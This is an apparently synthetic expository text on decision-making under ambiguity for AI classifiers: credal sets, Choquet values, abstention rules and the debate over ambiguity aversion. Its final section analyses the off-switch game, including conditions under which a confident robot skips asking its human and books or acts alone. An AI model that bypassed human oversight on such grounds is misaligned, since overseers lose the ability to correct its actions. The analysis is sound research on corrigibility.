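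The set can still exclude the true probability. Löhr and colleagues give the example of a fair coin that lands heads six times in ten. At a level of 0.9, the set excludes one half because that probability has a relative likelihood of about 0.82.

A neural network has far too many possible settings to check them all. Löhr and colleagues instead train one network to fit the data as well as they can, then train others and stop each one early, when its likelihood relative to the first reaches a preset level. Each of these other networks starts out assigning nearly all its probability to one class, with the classes spread across the ensemble, so the set begins very wide and shrinks during training. On images and texts that many people had labelled, these sets could contain the distribution of human labels far more often than the sets from an earlier ensemble method.

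Wide sets make unfamiliar cases harder to recognize. Löhr and colleagues tested whether networks trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, were more uncertain about photographs of house numbers. Their score was the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. The score fell from 0.948 at a level of 1 to 0.582 at a level of 0.2, because the sets for familiar images had widened too.

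Training many networks also takes too much compute for the largest models. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) keeps the relative-likelihood criterion but avoids retraining an ensemble. It shifts the outputs of one trained model and checks how far they can move before the model's relative likelihood falls below the chosen level.

### When the Choquet value is below the worst case

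In the example with three copies, the Choquet value of −0.2 was lower than the expected payoff under any copy or mixture of copies. Chau and colleagues prove that the Choquet value never exceeds the worst-case expectation over the credal set, though it can be lower. By Schmeidler's theorem, the two are equal when the capacity is supermodular and the credal set contains the capacity's whole core.

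The three copies meet only supermodularity, which holds for every lower probability on three states. The core also contains the distribution (0.68, 0.18, 0.14), which combines copy 2's chance of being right with copy 3's chance of harm, although no mixture of the copies has both. Keeping only the minimum for each event therefore discards the information that ruled this distribution out.

With four states the values can differ even if the set is the whole core. Suppose a model diagnoses two patients and scores one point for each right diagnosis. Each diagnosis has a known chance of one half of being right, but nobody knows how the errors are related. Under the "split" distribution exactly one diagnosis is right, and under the "joint" distribution both are right or both are wrong:

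| State | Score | Split | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: both right | 2 | 0 | ½ |
| b: only the first right | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| c: only the second right | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| d: both wrong | 0 | 0 | ½ |

The expected score is 1 under both distributions and every mixture of them, so the worst-case expectation is 1. The Choquet integral starts from the lowest score, 0, and adds the lower probabilities of scoring at least 1 and of scoring 2. The first is ½, from the joint distribution, and the second is 0, from the split distribution, so the Choquet value is ½. This is below the worst-case expectation because each lower probability comes from the distribution that minimizes it, and no single distribution minimizes both.

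This capacity is not supermodular, because the weights of "first right" and "second right" (½ each) sum to more than the weights of "at least one right" (½) and "both right" (0). This leads to odd decisions. If abstaining is worth 0.4 per patient, the system answers for either patient alone, because answering is worth 0.5. If it has to answer for both or neither, it abstains, because answering for both is also worth 0.5 and abstaining is worth 0.8. With maxmin expected utility over the same set, the system answers in every case.

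But maxmin expected utility has a drawback too, because for this set it violates the comonotonic independence axiom behind the Choquet integral. A bet on "at least one right" has a worst-case value of ½, the same as a sure ½. If each is mixed equally with a bet on "both right", the values become ½ and ¼ respectively, even though none of these acts hedges another. A designer has to choose between the axiom and the worst-case reading of the credal set.

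The choice makes no difference for a single right-or-wrong answer. Such an answer has only two possible payoffs, so both rules depend only on the lowest probability of being right. The rules can disagree only when there are at least three payoffs, such as for right, harmless and harmful answers.

### Why designers use probability intervals

A general capacity on n states needs 2^n − 2 weights, according to *Characterizing the Set of Coherent Lower Previsions* (2012). For 20 possible diagnoses, that is over a million. *Machine Learning with the Sugeno Integral* (2020) warns that a capacity this flexible can also overfit the training data.

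Probability intervals need only 2n numbers, a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each state. The weight of an event then follows from the bounds:

ν(A) = the larger of (the sum of l over states in A) and (1 − the sum of u over states outside A).

Vu, Destercke and Pichon (2026), in *Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities*, credit De Campos and colleagues with proving in 1994 that this capacity is always supermodular. Its core is exactly the set of distributions that respect the intervals, so an act's Choquet value equals its worst-case expectation over that set. To evaluate one act, the system needs at most n − 1 weights, which it can compute from the formula without listing every event.

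Intervals produce this agreement by enlarging the set. In the example with two patients, each of the four states has a probability between 0 and ½. A distribution with half its weight on "both wrong" and half on "only the first right" fits these intervals and gives an expected score of ½, so the worst case falls to the Choquet value. The weight of "first right" also falls from ½ to 0, because the intervals leave out the fact that each diagnosis has an even chance of being right. Löhr and colleagues acknowledge that intervals produce larger sets than necessary and suggest mixtures of the networks' predictions as a tighter alternative.

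Another approach estimates weights for only a few events. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) trains a network to output a belief function, which is always supermodular. With ten classes, there are 1,013 sets of two or more classes, but the network keeps only a small number of them, 20 in one experiment.

### Evidence close to the new case

The networks in the ensembles above all train on the same data, so the width of the set depends largely on the training procedure. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the width depend on how much training data resembles the new case.

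Their method needs only one trained network. It stores the network's embedding of each training example, a list of numbers that the network computes before it assigns probabilities. For a new patient, the method finds the 200 training examples with the closest embeddings and gives each a weight between 0 and 1 that falls with distance. Each example then counts as that fraction of a trial. If all the nearby examples are pneumonia cases and their weights sum to 5, the lower probability of pneumonia at a level of 0.05 is 0.55, as in the calculation by hand. For a patient far from the training data, the sum approaches zero and the interval widens towards the full range from 0 to 1.

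Löhr and colleagues trained networks on images of blood cells and corrupted the test images in 11 ways, at five levels of severity. As severity rose, accuracy fell sharply and the local method's intervals widened substantially, but the ensembles' average interval width hardly changed. A similar test on CIFAR-10 gave the same pattern.

They also measured how well each method recognized images from outside its training data. The scores below use the same scale as before, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

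| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Credal wrapper | Relative-likelihood ensemble | Decalibration | Local method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.918 | 0.913 | 0.859 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet (other objects) | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.857 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.971 | 0.969 | 0.911 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places | 0.920 | 0.917 | 0.871 | 0.941 |
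| Blood cells | Tissue slides (PathMNIST) | 0.773 | 0.573 | 0.730 | 0.906 |
| Blood cells | Retinas | 0.067 | 0.105 | 0.258 | 0.995 |
| Blood cells | Breast scans | 0.025 | 0.043 | 0.095 | 0.983 |

The gains on CIFAR-10 are small, but those on the medical images are large, because the other methods were usually more certain about a retina or a breast scan than about the blood cells they had trained on. An abstention rule that relied on those methods' sets would tend to answer when it should abstain.

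A method can rank patients well by unfamiliarity even when its intervals are far too narrow for its lower probabilities to be trusted against a threshold of 0.8. The local method's detection scores come from a plausibility level of 0.95. At that level, if all the nearby examples have the same diagnosis, its lower probability stays above 0.8 until their weights sum to less than about 0.23, which is less than a quarter of the weight of one identical training case. Löhr and colleagues also cite critics who argue that a classifier's uncertainty about labels is the wrong quantity for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They do not claim to settle that dispute, but note that their method compares each new case directly with the training data.

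### A rule for the largest losses

Maxmin expected utility guards against a wrong probability, but it can still accept a small known chance of disaster if the average is good. Löhr and colleagues therefore combine their credal sets with conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst share τ of losses. At τ = 0.05, for example, this is the average of the worst 5%. For a cut-off v, their rule chooses the act that minimizes

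the maximum, over all P in the credal set, of the expected value under P of max(loss − v, 0).

Losses below v count as zero. The designers choose v on held-out data to minimize the average of the worst losses. With τ = 1 the rule reduces to ordinary maxmin, and with a plausibility level of 1 it uses only the best-fitting distribution.

A simulated hospital triage in the study uses these costs:

| Act | Healthy | Flu | Sepsis |
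|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Treat for flu | 6 | 1 | 14 |
| Intensive care | 8 | 4 | 2 |

If a patient certainly does not have flu and the chance of sepsis is between 0 and 0.3, the highest expected cost is 6 for sending the patient home, 8.4 for treating flu and 8 for intensive care, so maxmin sends the patient home. With v = 5, the tail-loss rule counts only the part of each cost above 5. The worst cases are then 4.5 for sending the patient home, 3.4 for treating flu and 3 for intensive care, so this rule chooses intensive care. If the chance of sepsis were at most 0.02, the tail-loss worst case for sending the patient home would be 0.3, and both rules would choose it.

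When the credal set consists of intervals, each of these worst cases is a Choquet value with the sign reversed. For a fixed v, the rule is therefore Choquet expected utility with a utility function that ignores differences between losses below v. If v is 5, it ranks a sure loss of 1 and a sure loss of 4 equally, which violates strict risk monotonicity. A hospital could use average loss to break such ties.

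In the triage simulation, the training data contained only about six cases of an unusual form of sepsis. Trusting the best-fitting probabilities gave an average loss of 10.2 over the worst 10% of patients (the tail loss). The local method with the tail-loss rule reduced this to 6.7, while the mean loss over all patients rose from 1.63 to 1.97. Applying the same rule to the best-fitting probabilities or to the credal wrapper's intervals also lowered the tail loss, but at about three times the mean loss, because it sent almost every patient to intensive care. With 30 unusual cases in the training data, the local method no longer had an advantage: its tail loss was 6.49, compared with 6.36 for the credal wrapper.

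Löhr and colleagues also tested the rule on corrupted tissue images, with losses that depended on the probability assigned to the true class. At every severity and every τ they tried, the local method's tail loss was no higher than that of the credal wrapper with the same rule or of two methods that train networks to avoid large losses. Its mean loss was slightly higher on mildly corrupted images and lower on badly corrupted ones. Tail loss alone is easy to reduce, though, because the predictions approach equal probabilities for every class as the plausibility level approaches zero. Such predictions avoid very large losses but give a doctor no information about the tissue.

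### The driving task

The last test shows most clearly what a credal set adds. A simulated car can reach its goal by a short route through three hazardous cells or by a long, safe detour. Each hazardous cell causes a crash with probability 0.1, so the short route ends in a crash about 27% of the time. The short route still has the higher expected reward, 20.4 against 14 for the detour. The car must plan from a fixed record in which each hazardous cell appears k times, with k from 1 to 50.

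A planner that maximized expected reward under the best-fitting probabilities took the short route almost every time. Another planner used the same probabilities with the tail-loss objective, but it also drove into the hazard when the record contained no crash, because it estimated the danger as zero. Records without a crash are common when data are scarce. A hazardous cell has a 43% chance of producing no crash in eight visits.

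The credal planner used a relative-likelihood threshold of 0.15. After k visits without a crash, its upper probability of a crash was 1 − 0.15^(1/k), which is 0.85 after one visit, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. It took the detour at every k and never crashed. Löhr and colleagues found the same on a much larger map, where the short route caused a crash about 13.5% of the time.

The crash rate was zero partly because the detour was designed without real hazards. The credal set explains only some of the car's caution. By the study's figures, a planner that maximized worst-case expected reward over the same intervals would take the detour after eight safe visits to each hazardous cell but the short route after twenty. The tail-loss objective keeps the car on the detour even when data are plentiful, which lowers its average reward by 6.4 points per drive. The detour also needs good data,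 because the small upper crash probabilities of its cells add up. Even with 1,000 safe visits recorded for each cell, its worst-case crash risk was 4.6%.

None of these tests lets the system abstain at a known payoff, although intensive care and the detour play a similar role. Löhr and colleagues leave open whether their sets can have formal guarantees like those of conformal prediction, a method that limits how often a set of possible labels misses the true one. They also say their method's dependence on the embedding needs closer study. If a network maps an unfamiliar lung disease close to ordinary pneumonia, their method will count the pneumonia cases as evidence and return a narrow interval.

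The hand calculation counted independent trials, whereas the local method weights patients by similarity. How many trials a similar patient counts as depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance. The designers set this by a rule of thumb, using one formula for the images and another for the triage simulation. A slower decline would increase the evidence for every patient and narrow the intervals without any new data.

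## Choosing how averse to ambiguity the system should be

After estimating a range of plausible probabilities, we still have to choose how much weight to give the bottom of the range. Suppose the pneumonia model is right 90% of the time on images like those it was trained on, and 40% of the time after a distribution shift, such as a new scanner. If the chance of a shift is q, its overall accuracy is 0.9 − 0.5q. With the usual payoffs (1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining), the model should answer when its overall accuracy is at least 0.8, which requires q to be at most 0.2.

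### Averaging over possible shifts

A Bayesian designer assigns the shift a single probability, q, and averages the model's accuracy with and without it. If q is 10%, the average accuracy is 0.85, answering is worth 0.25, and the model answers. This approach needs no setting for caution and uses the same q for every decision. It also uses what the hospital knows about its own equipment. If good records show a 10% chance of a new scanner, the shift is an ordinary risk without ambiguity.

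Now suppose the hospital knows only that q is between 0 and 30%. The accuracy is then between 0.75 and 0.9, and the worst-case rule abstains. A Bayesian who sets q at 25% abstains too. In any single choice between one answer and a sure payoff, some prior gives the same decision as the worst-case rule, because the designer can adopt the least favourable distribution as the prior.

This doesn't extend to several decisions at once. Suppose the ward also has a heart-failure model, trained mostly on images from the new scanner, that is right 78% of the time without the shift and 98% with it. Its accuracy is 0.78 + 0.2q, so a Bayesian lets it answer when q is at least 0.1. The Bayesian lets the other model answer when q is at most 0.2, so at least one of the two answers under any prior. The worst-case rule makes both abstain, because their lowest accuracies, 0.75 and 0.78, are below 0.8.

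The double abstention has a price. Take two pneumonia questions and five heart-failure questions, all subject to the same shift:

| | Two pneumonia answers | Five heart-failure answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shift | −4.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Answering all seven questions has an expected payoff of 0.5 whatever the chance of a shift. A system using the worst-case rule forgoes this payoff if it evaluates the questions one at a time, but accepts it if it evaluates them as a batch. A designer who uses the rule should therefore apply it to whole batches where possible.

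### Partial aversion

The Hurwicz criterion from earlier is a simple compromise that puts weight α on the bottom of the range and 1 − α on the top. The pneumonia model's accuracy then counts as 0.9 − 0.15α, so it answers if α is at most 2/3. The heart-failure model's accuracy runs from 0.78 to 0.84 and counts as 0.84 − 0.06α, which happens to give the same cut-off, so both models answer at α = 0.5.

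This rule ignores everything between the two ends. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) offers an alternative that uses the whole range. It values an act f at

E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])].

The inner expectation is the act's expected utility under one plausible distribution π. The function φ transforms that number, and the outer expectation averages the results using μ, a subjective probability over the plausible distributions. The rule is Bayesian if φ is linear, while a concave φ gives more weight than μ does to distributions under which the act has low expected utility.

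Suppose μ gives 2/3 to "q is 0" and 1/3 to "q is 0.3". The average q is 0.1, as in the Bayesian example. Answering has an expected payoff of 0.5 in the first case and −0.25 in the second. With φ(x) = −exp(−ax), a larger a means more aversion, and the sure payoff that is as good as answering changes as follows:

| a | Equivalent sure payoff | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.25 | Answer |
| 2 | 0.11 | Answer |
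| 10 | −0.14 | Abstain |
| Very large | −0.25 | Abstain |

The model switches to abstaining when a exceeds about 4, but this threshold depends on how the designer separates risk from ambiguity. If the plausible distributions are instead "shift" and "no shift", with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the expected payoffs are −2 and 0.5. Their weighted average is still 0.25, but the model now abstains once a exceeds about 0.6. A value of a chosen by one hospital is therefore of little use to another that divides the uncertainty differently.

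Klibanoff and colleagues consider it a key feature of their model that μ describes the ambiguity and φ the attitude to it. But a designer who could not name a chance of shift must then assign a probability to each possible chance. This is easier to defend when data could eventually settle the question. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives axioms for the smooth model and studies the case where the decision maker believes that the true distribution can be recovered from data. On the ward, enough confirmed diagnoses from the new scanner would reveal the model's accuracy there.

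The list of distributions may not include an accurate one. *Misspecification Averse Preferences* (Maselli, 2025) separates doubt about which listed distribution fits best from doubt about whether even that one is accurate. For each listed distribution, the decision maker also considers nearby ones, with a penalty that grows with distance, and then combines the resulting values across the list. The smooth model is the special case in which the decision maker fully trusts whichever distribution fits best. Another special case uses the worst of the resulting values.

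The two attitudes can lead to abstention for different reasons. With the relative-entropy penalty from the section on axioms and β = 2, answering at a stated probability of 0.9 was worth −0.50. A system with that much distrust would abstain even if it knew that no shift had occurred. Scanner data can show which listed model fits best, but a system may need a separate setting for unlisted shifts.

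### Raiffa's coin

In 1961, Howard Raiffa objected that anyone can remove ambiguity by flipping a coin. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) illustrates the argument with two urns. One holds 49 white and 51 red balls, and the other holds 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown mixture. Many people bet on white. But someone who flips a fair coin, then bets on green if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails, has a 50% chance of winning whatever the mixture, compared with 49% for a bet on white.

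Kuzmics and colleagues cite a result, based on Abraham Wald's work in statistics, that applies to any decision maker who can randomize and is sure to follow the outcome. If such a decision maker's choices fit the standard theories of ambiguity aversion, they are also consistent with expected utility. An ambiguity-averse system that used a random number generator and always followed its result would therefore behave like a Bayesian system with some prior.

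For a single diagnosis, the coin matters less than this suggests. When L, the loss from a wrong answer, is above 1, flipping a coin between two answers is worth less than abstaining, as we saw earlier. A biased coin doesn't help either, because with L above 1, a random mixture of the two answers has a positive worst case only if one of the answers has one by itself.

With k possible diagnoses, exactly one of them right, a random pick is worth at least zero only if L is at most 1/(k − 1). In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) uses this kind of arithmetic to argue for opting out. In Nehring's version of Pascal's wager, many possible gods each demand exclusive loyalty, and no evidence favours any one of them. If one of them exists, following the right faith is worth 9, following a wrong one −11, and a secular life −10. With m faiths, a random choice averages −11 + 20/m, which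 is worse than a secular life once m exceeds 20. If there is no god, the secular life is better anyway. Picking a faith for an arbitrary reason is no better founded than picking at random, so Nehring's character stays secular. A system with thirty equally unsupported diagnoses could abstain for the same reason.

Raiffa's objection still applies across patients, even at L = 4. If the ward picks one of the seven questions above at random and answers only that one, the expected payoff is about 0.07 with or without the shift. This random choice passes the worst-case test, even though each answer on its own fails it.

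### Before or after the state

Whether the coin removes ambiguity also depends on the order of evaluation. *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty* (Monet and Vergopoulos, 2023) compares two orders. In Schmeidler's theory, the state comes before the coin, so the system averages over the coin within each state and then takes the Choquet integral over states. In the paper's reversed version, the system takes a Choquet integral for each side of the coin and then averages the two.

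In the earlier example with ν(A) = ν(not A) = 0.3 and a loss of 0.5 for a wrong answer, either answer alone was worth −0.05, while choosing by coin flip was worth 0.25 in both states. If the state comes first, the system therefore flips the coin. If the coin comes first, either result leaves the system with an answer worth −0.05, so the average is also −0.05 and the system abstains.

Monet and Vergopoulos regard both orders as equally plausible in general and note that in many decision problems it is unclear which is right. It is unclear on the ward, because the patient's illness exists before the flip but the ward learns of it afterwards. A person who dislikes ambiguity may want to flip again after seeing heads, but engineers can make a program follow the first flip. If they do, the answers chosen by coin will be right about half the time whatever the illness, which favours the state-first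 calculation.

Kuzmics and colleagues tested whether people accept the argument once they have heard it. Some participants could choose the coin as a fourth bet, which the experimenters would carry out for them. Before choosing, some groups watched two videos, one showing that the coin wins half the time for either colour of ball, the other that neither side of the coin gives a known chance. The share betting on white was:

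| | No video | Both videos |
|---|---|---|
| Coin not offered | 45% | 58% |
| Coin offered | 37% | 23% |

The groups had only 54 to 60 people each, so the rise in the first row could be chance. But the gap between the rows after both videos is unlikely to be chance. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that people find ambiguity aversion appealing on reflection where the theories allow it. However, 23% still chose white when a better bet was on offer, which no standard theory of ambiguity aversion permits.

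### When guarding against shift is a bonus for abstaining

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) connects caution about distribution shift with an ordinary reward for abstaining. An algorithm learns from data on past patients which of two treatments to give, and may abstain. When it abstains, it receives the average outcome of the two treatments, as if the treatment were chosen by a coin flip, plus a fixed bonus p.

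The algorithm uses half of the data to find the best policy and others that do almost as well. It modifies each of these to abstain wherever it disagrees with the best one, then uses the other half of the data to choose among the modified policies. With n patients, its shortfall against the best policy that never abstains shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Without a bonus for abstaining, the guarantee is only about 1/√n. Part of the improvement arises because the algorithm's score includes the bonus.

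Suppose there is no bonus, but the outcomes for each kind of patient may have shifted by up to r in Wasserstein distance since the data were collected. This distance is the average amount by which outcomes have to move to turn one distribution into another. In the worst case, a policy that commits to a treatment loses r, while a coin flip loses only r/2 because each treatment gets half the weight. Sawarni and colleagues prove that maximizing the worst-case outcome is the same as maximizing the ordinary average with a bonus of p = r/2 for abstaining.

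For example, suppose two drugs have success rates of 0.62 and 0.55. If r = 0.1, the better drug's worst case is 0.52 and the coin's is 0.585 − 0.05 = 0.535, so the policy abstains. If r = 0.05, the worst cases are 0.57 and 0.56, so it prescribes the better drug. In general, it abstains when the drugs' success rates differ by less than r.

The r/2 bonus depends on treating abstention as a coin flip evaluated after the state, as in Raiffa's argument. If the worst case could depend on the result of the flip, flipping the coin would also lose r, and the bonus would be zero. If abstaining had a known payoff that no shift could change, as on the ward, only acting would lose r, and the equivalent bonus would be r. Designers who want to use the result should first decide which kind of abstention their system has.

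### Is ambiguity aversion a bias?

The best-known critique, *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2009), argues that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behaviour that most economists would call absurd. For example, an ambiguity-averse person may let a sunk cost affect a later choice, or refuse free information to avoid abandoning a plan. Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that these behaviours reflect trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity.

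Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain Ellsberg's choices as a misapplied rule of thumb. Someone who offers a bet on a horse or sells a used car often knows more than the other party or can influence the odds. Caution is sensible in those cases, but people carry it over to urns that nobody is manipulating. This explanation requires no new theory of preferences.

The evidence for it is mixed. *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?* (Chen, 2024) reports an experiment in which other participants filled the urn, so the experimenter knew no more than the person betting. Participants preferred the ambiguous bet. But Chen also describes a study by Oechssler and Roomets, who filled an urn using an irregular box in which balls bounced off nails. The volunteers who hammered in the nails didn't know what the box was for, yet most participants still avoided ambiguity.

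Opinion on the discussion forum LessWrong has leaned the same way as the critique. One thread, *The Savage theorem and the Ellsberg paradox*, noted that early commenters were almost unanimous in calling ambiguity aversion a bias. A common argument is that everyone must eventually act, and acting means settling on a probability. But the two models on the ward show that the worst-case rule can choose an act without any single probability behind its decisions. A stronger argument is that much apparent ambiguity aversion is really suspicion, risk aversion or loss aversion. Suspicion is compatible with Bayesian reasoning, since a designer who suspects that someone has tampered with the images can include that in the prior.

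Defenders of ambiguity aversion object that a Bayesian needs some basis for choosing a prior. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) imagine a health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard set for newborns. The vaccine prevents deaths from a virus but can itself cause deaths, with unknown probabilities. They argue that it would be irrational to pick probabilities arbitrarily and act as if they were known, even though no axiom forbids doing so. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes beliefs reasonable.

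Gilboa and colleagues describe two common ways to decide under ambiguity: keep to a default unless there is good reason to leave it, or use a cautious rule, such as judging each option by its worst case. They consider neither perfectly rational, since the first permits status-quo bias and the second violates the sure-thing principle. The two lead to the same decision when a system chooses between answering and abstaining, if abstaining is the default and has a known payoff. A system that leaves this default only when answering has the higher expected payoff under every plausible distribution will answer in the same cases as one that compares the worst-case expected payoff of answering with the payoff of abstaining.

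Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly leave theories that allow incomplete preferences out of their critique, so a designer who finds their arguments convincing can still defend the worst-case threshold as a default for cases where the evidence doesn't decide. This defence doesn't work when answering and deferring both have ambiguous payoffs, because neither is then a natural default. Nehring agrees that the literature has not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational, but holds that ambiguity does call for departures from expected utility. In Nehring's view, the aim should be robustness, and ambiguity aversion is only a "semi-rational" substitute for it.

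### Setting δ and α in practice

The debate gives a designer some grounds for choosing δ and α, though no theorem fixes either. Since δ measures distrust of the stated probabilities, it should be based on evidence of how accurate they are. Suppose that at earlier hospitals, predictions with a stated probability of 0.9 were right between 78% and 92% of the time. With α = 1, a δ of about 0.13 lowers 0.9 to 0.78, the low end of that range. δ would need to be larger at a new site with a different scanner and smaller at a site with a long record of its own.

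The choice of α should depend partly on whether anyone is working against the system. If fraudsters can alter images until the model returns a profitable diagnosis, they will look for the model's worst cases, so an α near 1 makes sense. The case for α = 1 is weaker when the images come from a new scanner, because no one is choosing them to defeat the model.

The hospital can also measure the attitude to ambiguity of the people responsible for the system. It could tell them that a model's accuracy is between 0.75 and 0.9 and ask what known accuracy they would consider equally good. If they say 0.81, α is 0.6, and the model would answer given the ward's payoffs. These people may be inconsistent too, but the hospital can ask them for their reasons.

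Designers should check that they haven't counted the same worry more than once. A hospital that distrusts a model might raise the loss for an error from 4 to 9, choose a low plausibility level that widens the credal set, and set α = 1. Each step might be reasonable alone, but together they could stop the model from answering anyone.

The worst-case rule does not account for what the system loses by abstaining too often. When q could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3, answering could score as much as 0.25 points per patient less than abstaining, while abstaining could score as much as 0.5 less than answering. Over 1,000 patients, these shortfalls come to 250 and 500 points. Savage's minimax regret rule chooses the act whose largest shortfall is smallest, so under this rule the model would answer. The loss from abstaining may be larger still if abstaining is worth less than zero.

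Sawarni and colleagues use data to choose the bonus for abstaining. Their method tries several bonuses from smallest to largest, up to 0.2 in their simulations, and replaces each abstention with the decision of an existing baseline policy. It stops at the first combined policy that beats the baseline on held-out data with high confidence, after correcting for the number of attempts. In simulations with at least 1,000 patients, it improved on the baseline more often than the methods they compared it with. With 500 or fewer, it did worse than simply testing the policy that looked best. A hospital could compare values of δ or α in the same way, with its standing protocol as the baseline. The test protects only against errors that can be detected in the held-out data, so a hospital cannot use data from before a shift to determine how much caution the shift will require.

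## Deferring to a person whose reliability is uncertain

Most of the examples so far compared answering with abstaining, not with deferring. The best-known analysis of deferral starts with the simplest case, a person who never makes a mistake.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three choices. It can take an action worth u to a person, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. The robot aims to benefit the person but doesn't know u. The person knows u and allows the action only if u is not negative.

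In every state, deferring therefore yields max(u, 0), which is at least as much as acting or stopping would yield. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that maximizes expected utility never loses by deferring, and strictly gains if it thinks u could be either positive or negative. The first half of this result doesn't require expected utility, because monotonicity alone makes deferring at least as good as acting or stopping, whatever the capacity.

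The capacity does affect how much the robot gains. The Choquet integral is additive for comonotonic acts, meaning that the value of their sum is the sum of their values. We can split the action's payoff into two such acts:

u = max(u, 0) + min(u, 0).

Both parts rise or stay constant as u rises, so they are comonotonic. Let G be the Choquet value of the first part and −B that of the second. Acting is then worth G − B, deferring is worth G, and stopping is worth 0, so deferring gains B over acting and G over stopping. A more ambiguity-averse capacity gives no event a higher weight, so it can only raise B and lower G. Pessimism therefore strengthens the case for deferring over acting but weakens the case for deferring over stopping.

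Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, repeats an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice, and its value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere from −40 to 60. With a neo-additive capacity and α = 1, Rob's options have these values:

| Option | δ = 0 | δ = 0.15 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 10 | 2.5 | −40 |
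| Ask Alice | 18 | 15.3 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, asking only ties with doing nothing. If asking had even a tiny cost, Rob would do nothing.

### A person who makes mistakes

The result depends on the person's decisions tracking u. If the person presses the switch at random, deferring is a mixture of acting and stopping, and it can't beat the better of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models an irrational person as one who minimizes utility. Deferring to that person yields min(u, 0), so by monotonicity acting and stopping are each at least as good as deferring.

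Most people fall somewhere in between. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with a known probability ε, whether u is positive or negative. If we average over the error within each state, deferring is worth

(1 − ε)G − εB.

This is at least as good as acting when ε ≤ B/(G + B). In a second example from Neth, the hotel's value lies between −10 and 90, so Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like it. Booking has an expected value of 40, and asking Alice has an expected value of 40.5 if she never errs. Rob stops asking once her error rate exceeds about 1.2%. With δ = 0.15 and α = 1, this limit rises to 5.3%, because the worst outcome of booking gets more weight. So if the error rate is known, ambiguity about the action makes Rob more willing to defer.

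Ambiguity about Alice's error rate has the opposite effect and makes Rob less willing to ask her. With the same δ and α, Rob asks if he knows her error rate is 5%. If it could be anywhere from 1% to 9%, the worst case is 9% and he books without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left it to future work to find policies that are robust to a whole class of human behaviour.

Neth draws a broader lesson from the first limit. For any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident robot will not defer. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying a person's values correctly. But if people can err, the robot's decision depends on its prior over those values, which is presumably just as hard to specify.

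"Deferring" can mean that the robot must carry out the person's answer, or that it hears the answer and then decides for itself. If Alice errs 2% of the time and Rob maximizes expected utility, binding deferral is worth slightly less than 40, while listening is worth exactly 40 because Rob would book regardless of her answer. Neth calls this "cold comfort", since a robot that listens may still ignore the person. In the ward example, the doctor's decision is binding.

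### A doctor whose accuracy is a range

The doctor on the ward doesn't know the right answer either, and makes a fresh diagnosis. In the running example with α = 1, the model's chance of being right counts as 0.765 and answering is worth −0.175. If the doctor is known to be right 85% of the time and a consultation costs 0.1, deferring is worth

−4 + 5 × 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.15,

and the model defers.

Now suppose the hospital knows only that the doctor's accuracy is between 75% and 95%. The worst case for deferring is −4 + 5 × 0.75 − 0.1 = −0.35, so the model abstains. If the ward needs a diagnosis and the model cannot abstain, it answers alone, because −0.175 is better than −0.35. The middle of the doctor's range is still 85%, so the decision changes only because the hospital knows less about the doctor.

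With ambiguity aversion α, answering is worth 0.575 − 0.75α and deferring is worth 0.65 − α. Deferring loses value faster as α rises because the doctor's range is wider than the model's (20 percentage points against 15). The model defers if α is below 0.3, answers if α is between 0.3 and about 0.77, and abstains above that. Greater ambiguity aversion therefore favours oversight over acting alone only when the overseer's reliability is known more precisely than the system's.

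This is a problem for hospitals, because a model is often easier to test than a doctor. Engineers can run a model on thousands of stored X-rays in a day, but the doctor's record has to come from cases that the model handed over. At α = 1, the lower bound on the doctor's accuracy must be at least 0.785 for deferring to beat answering, and at least 0.82 for it to beat abstaining. With the relative-likelihood method and a plausibility level of 0.05, a doctor who was right in 85% of checked cases needs a record of about 220 cases for the lower bound to reach 0.785, and about 940 for it to reach 0.82. Before a distribution shift, a worst-case rule may therefore favour the model simply because it has a longer test record.

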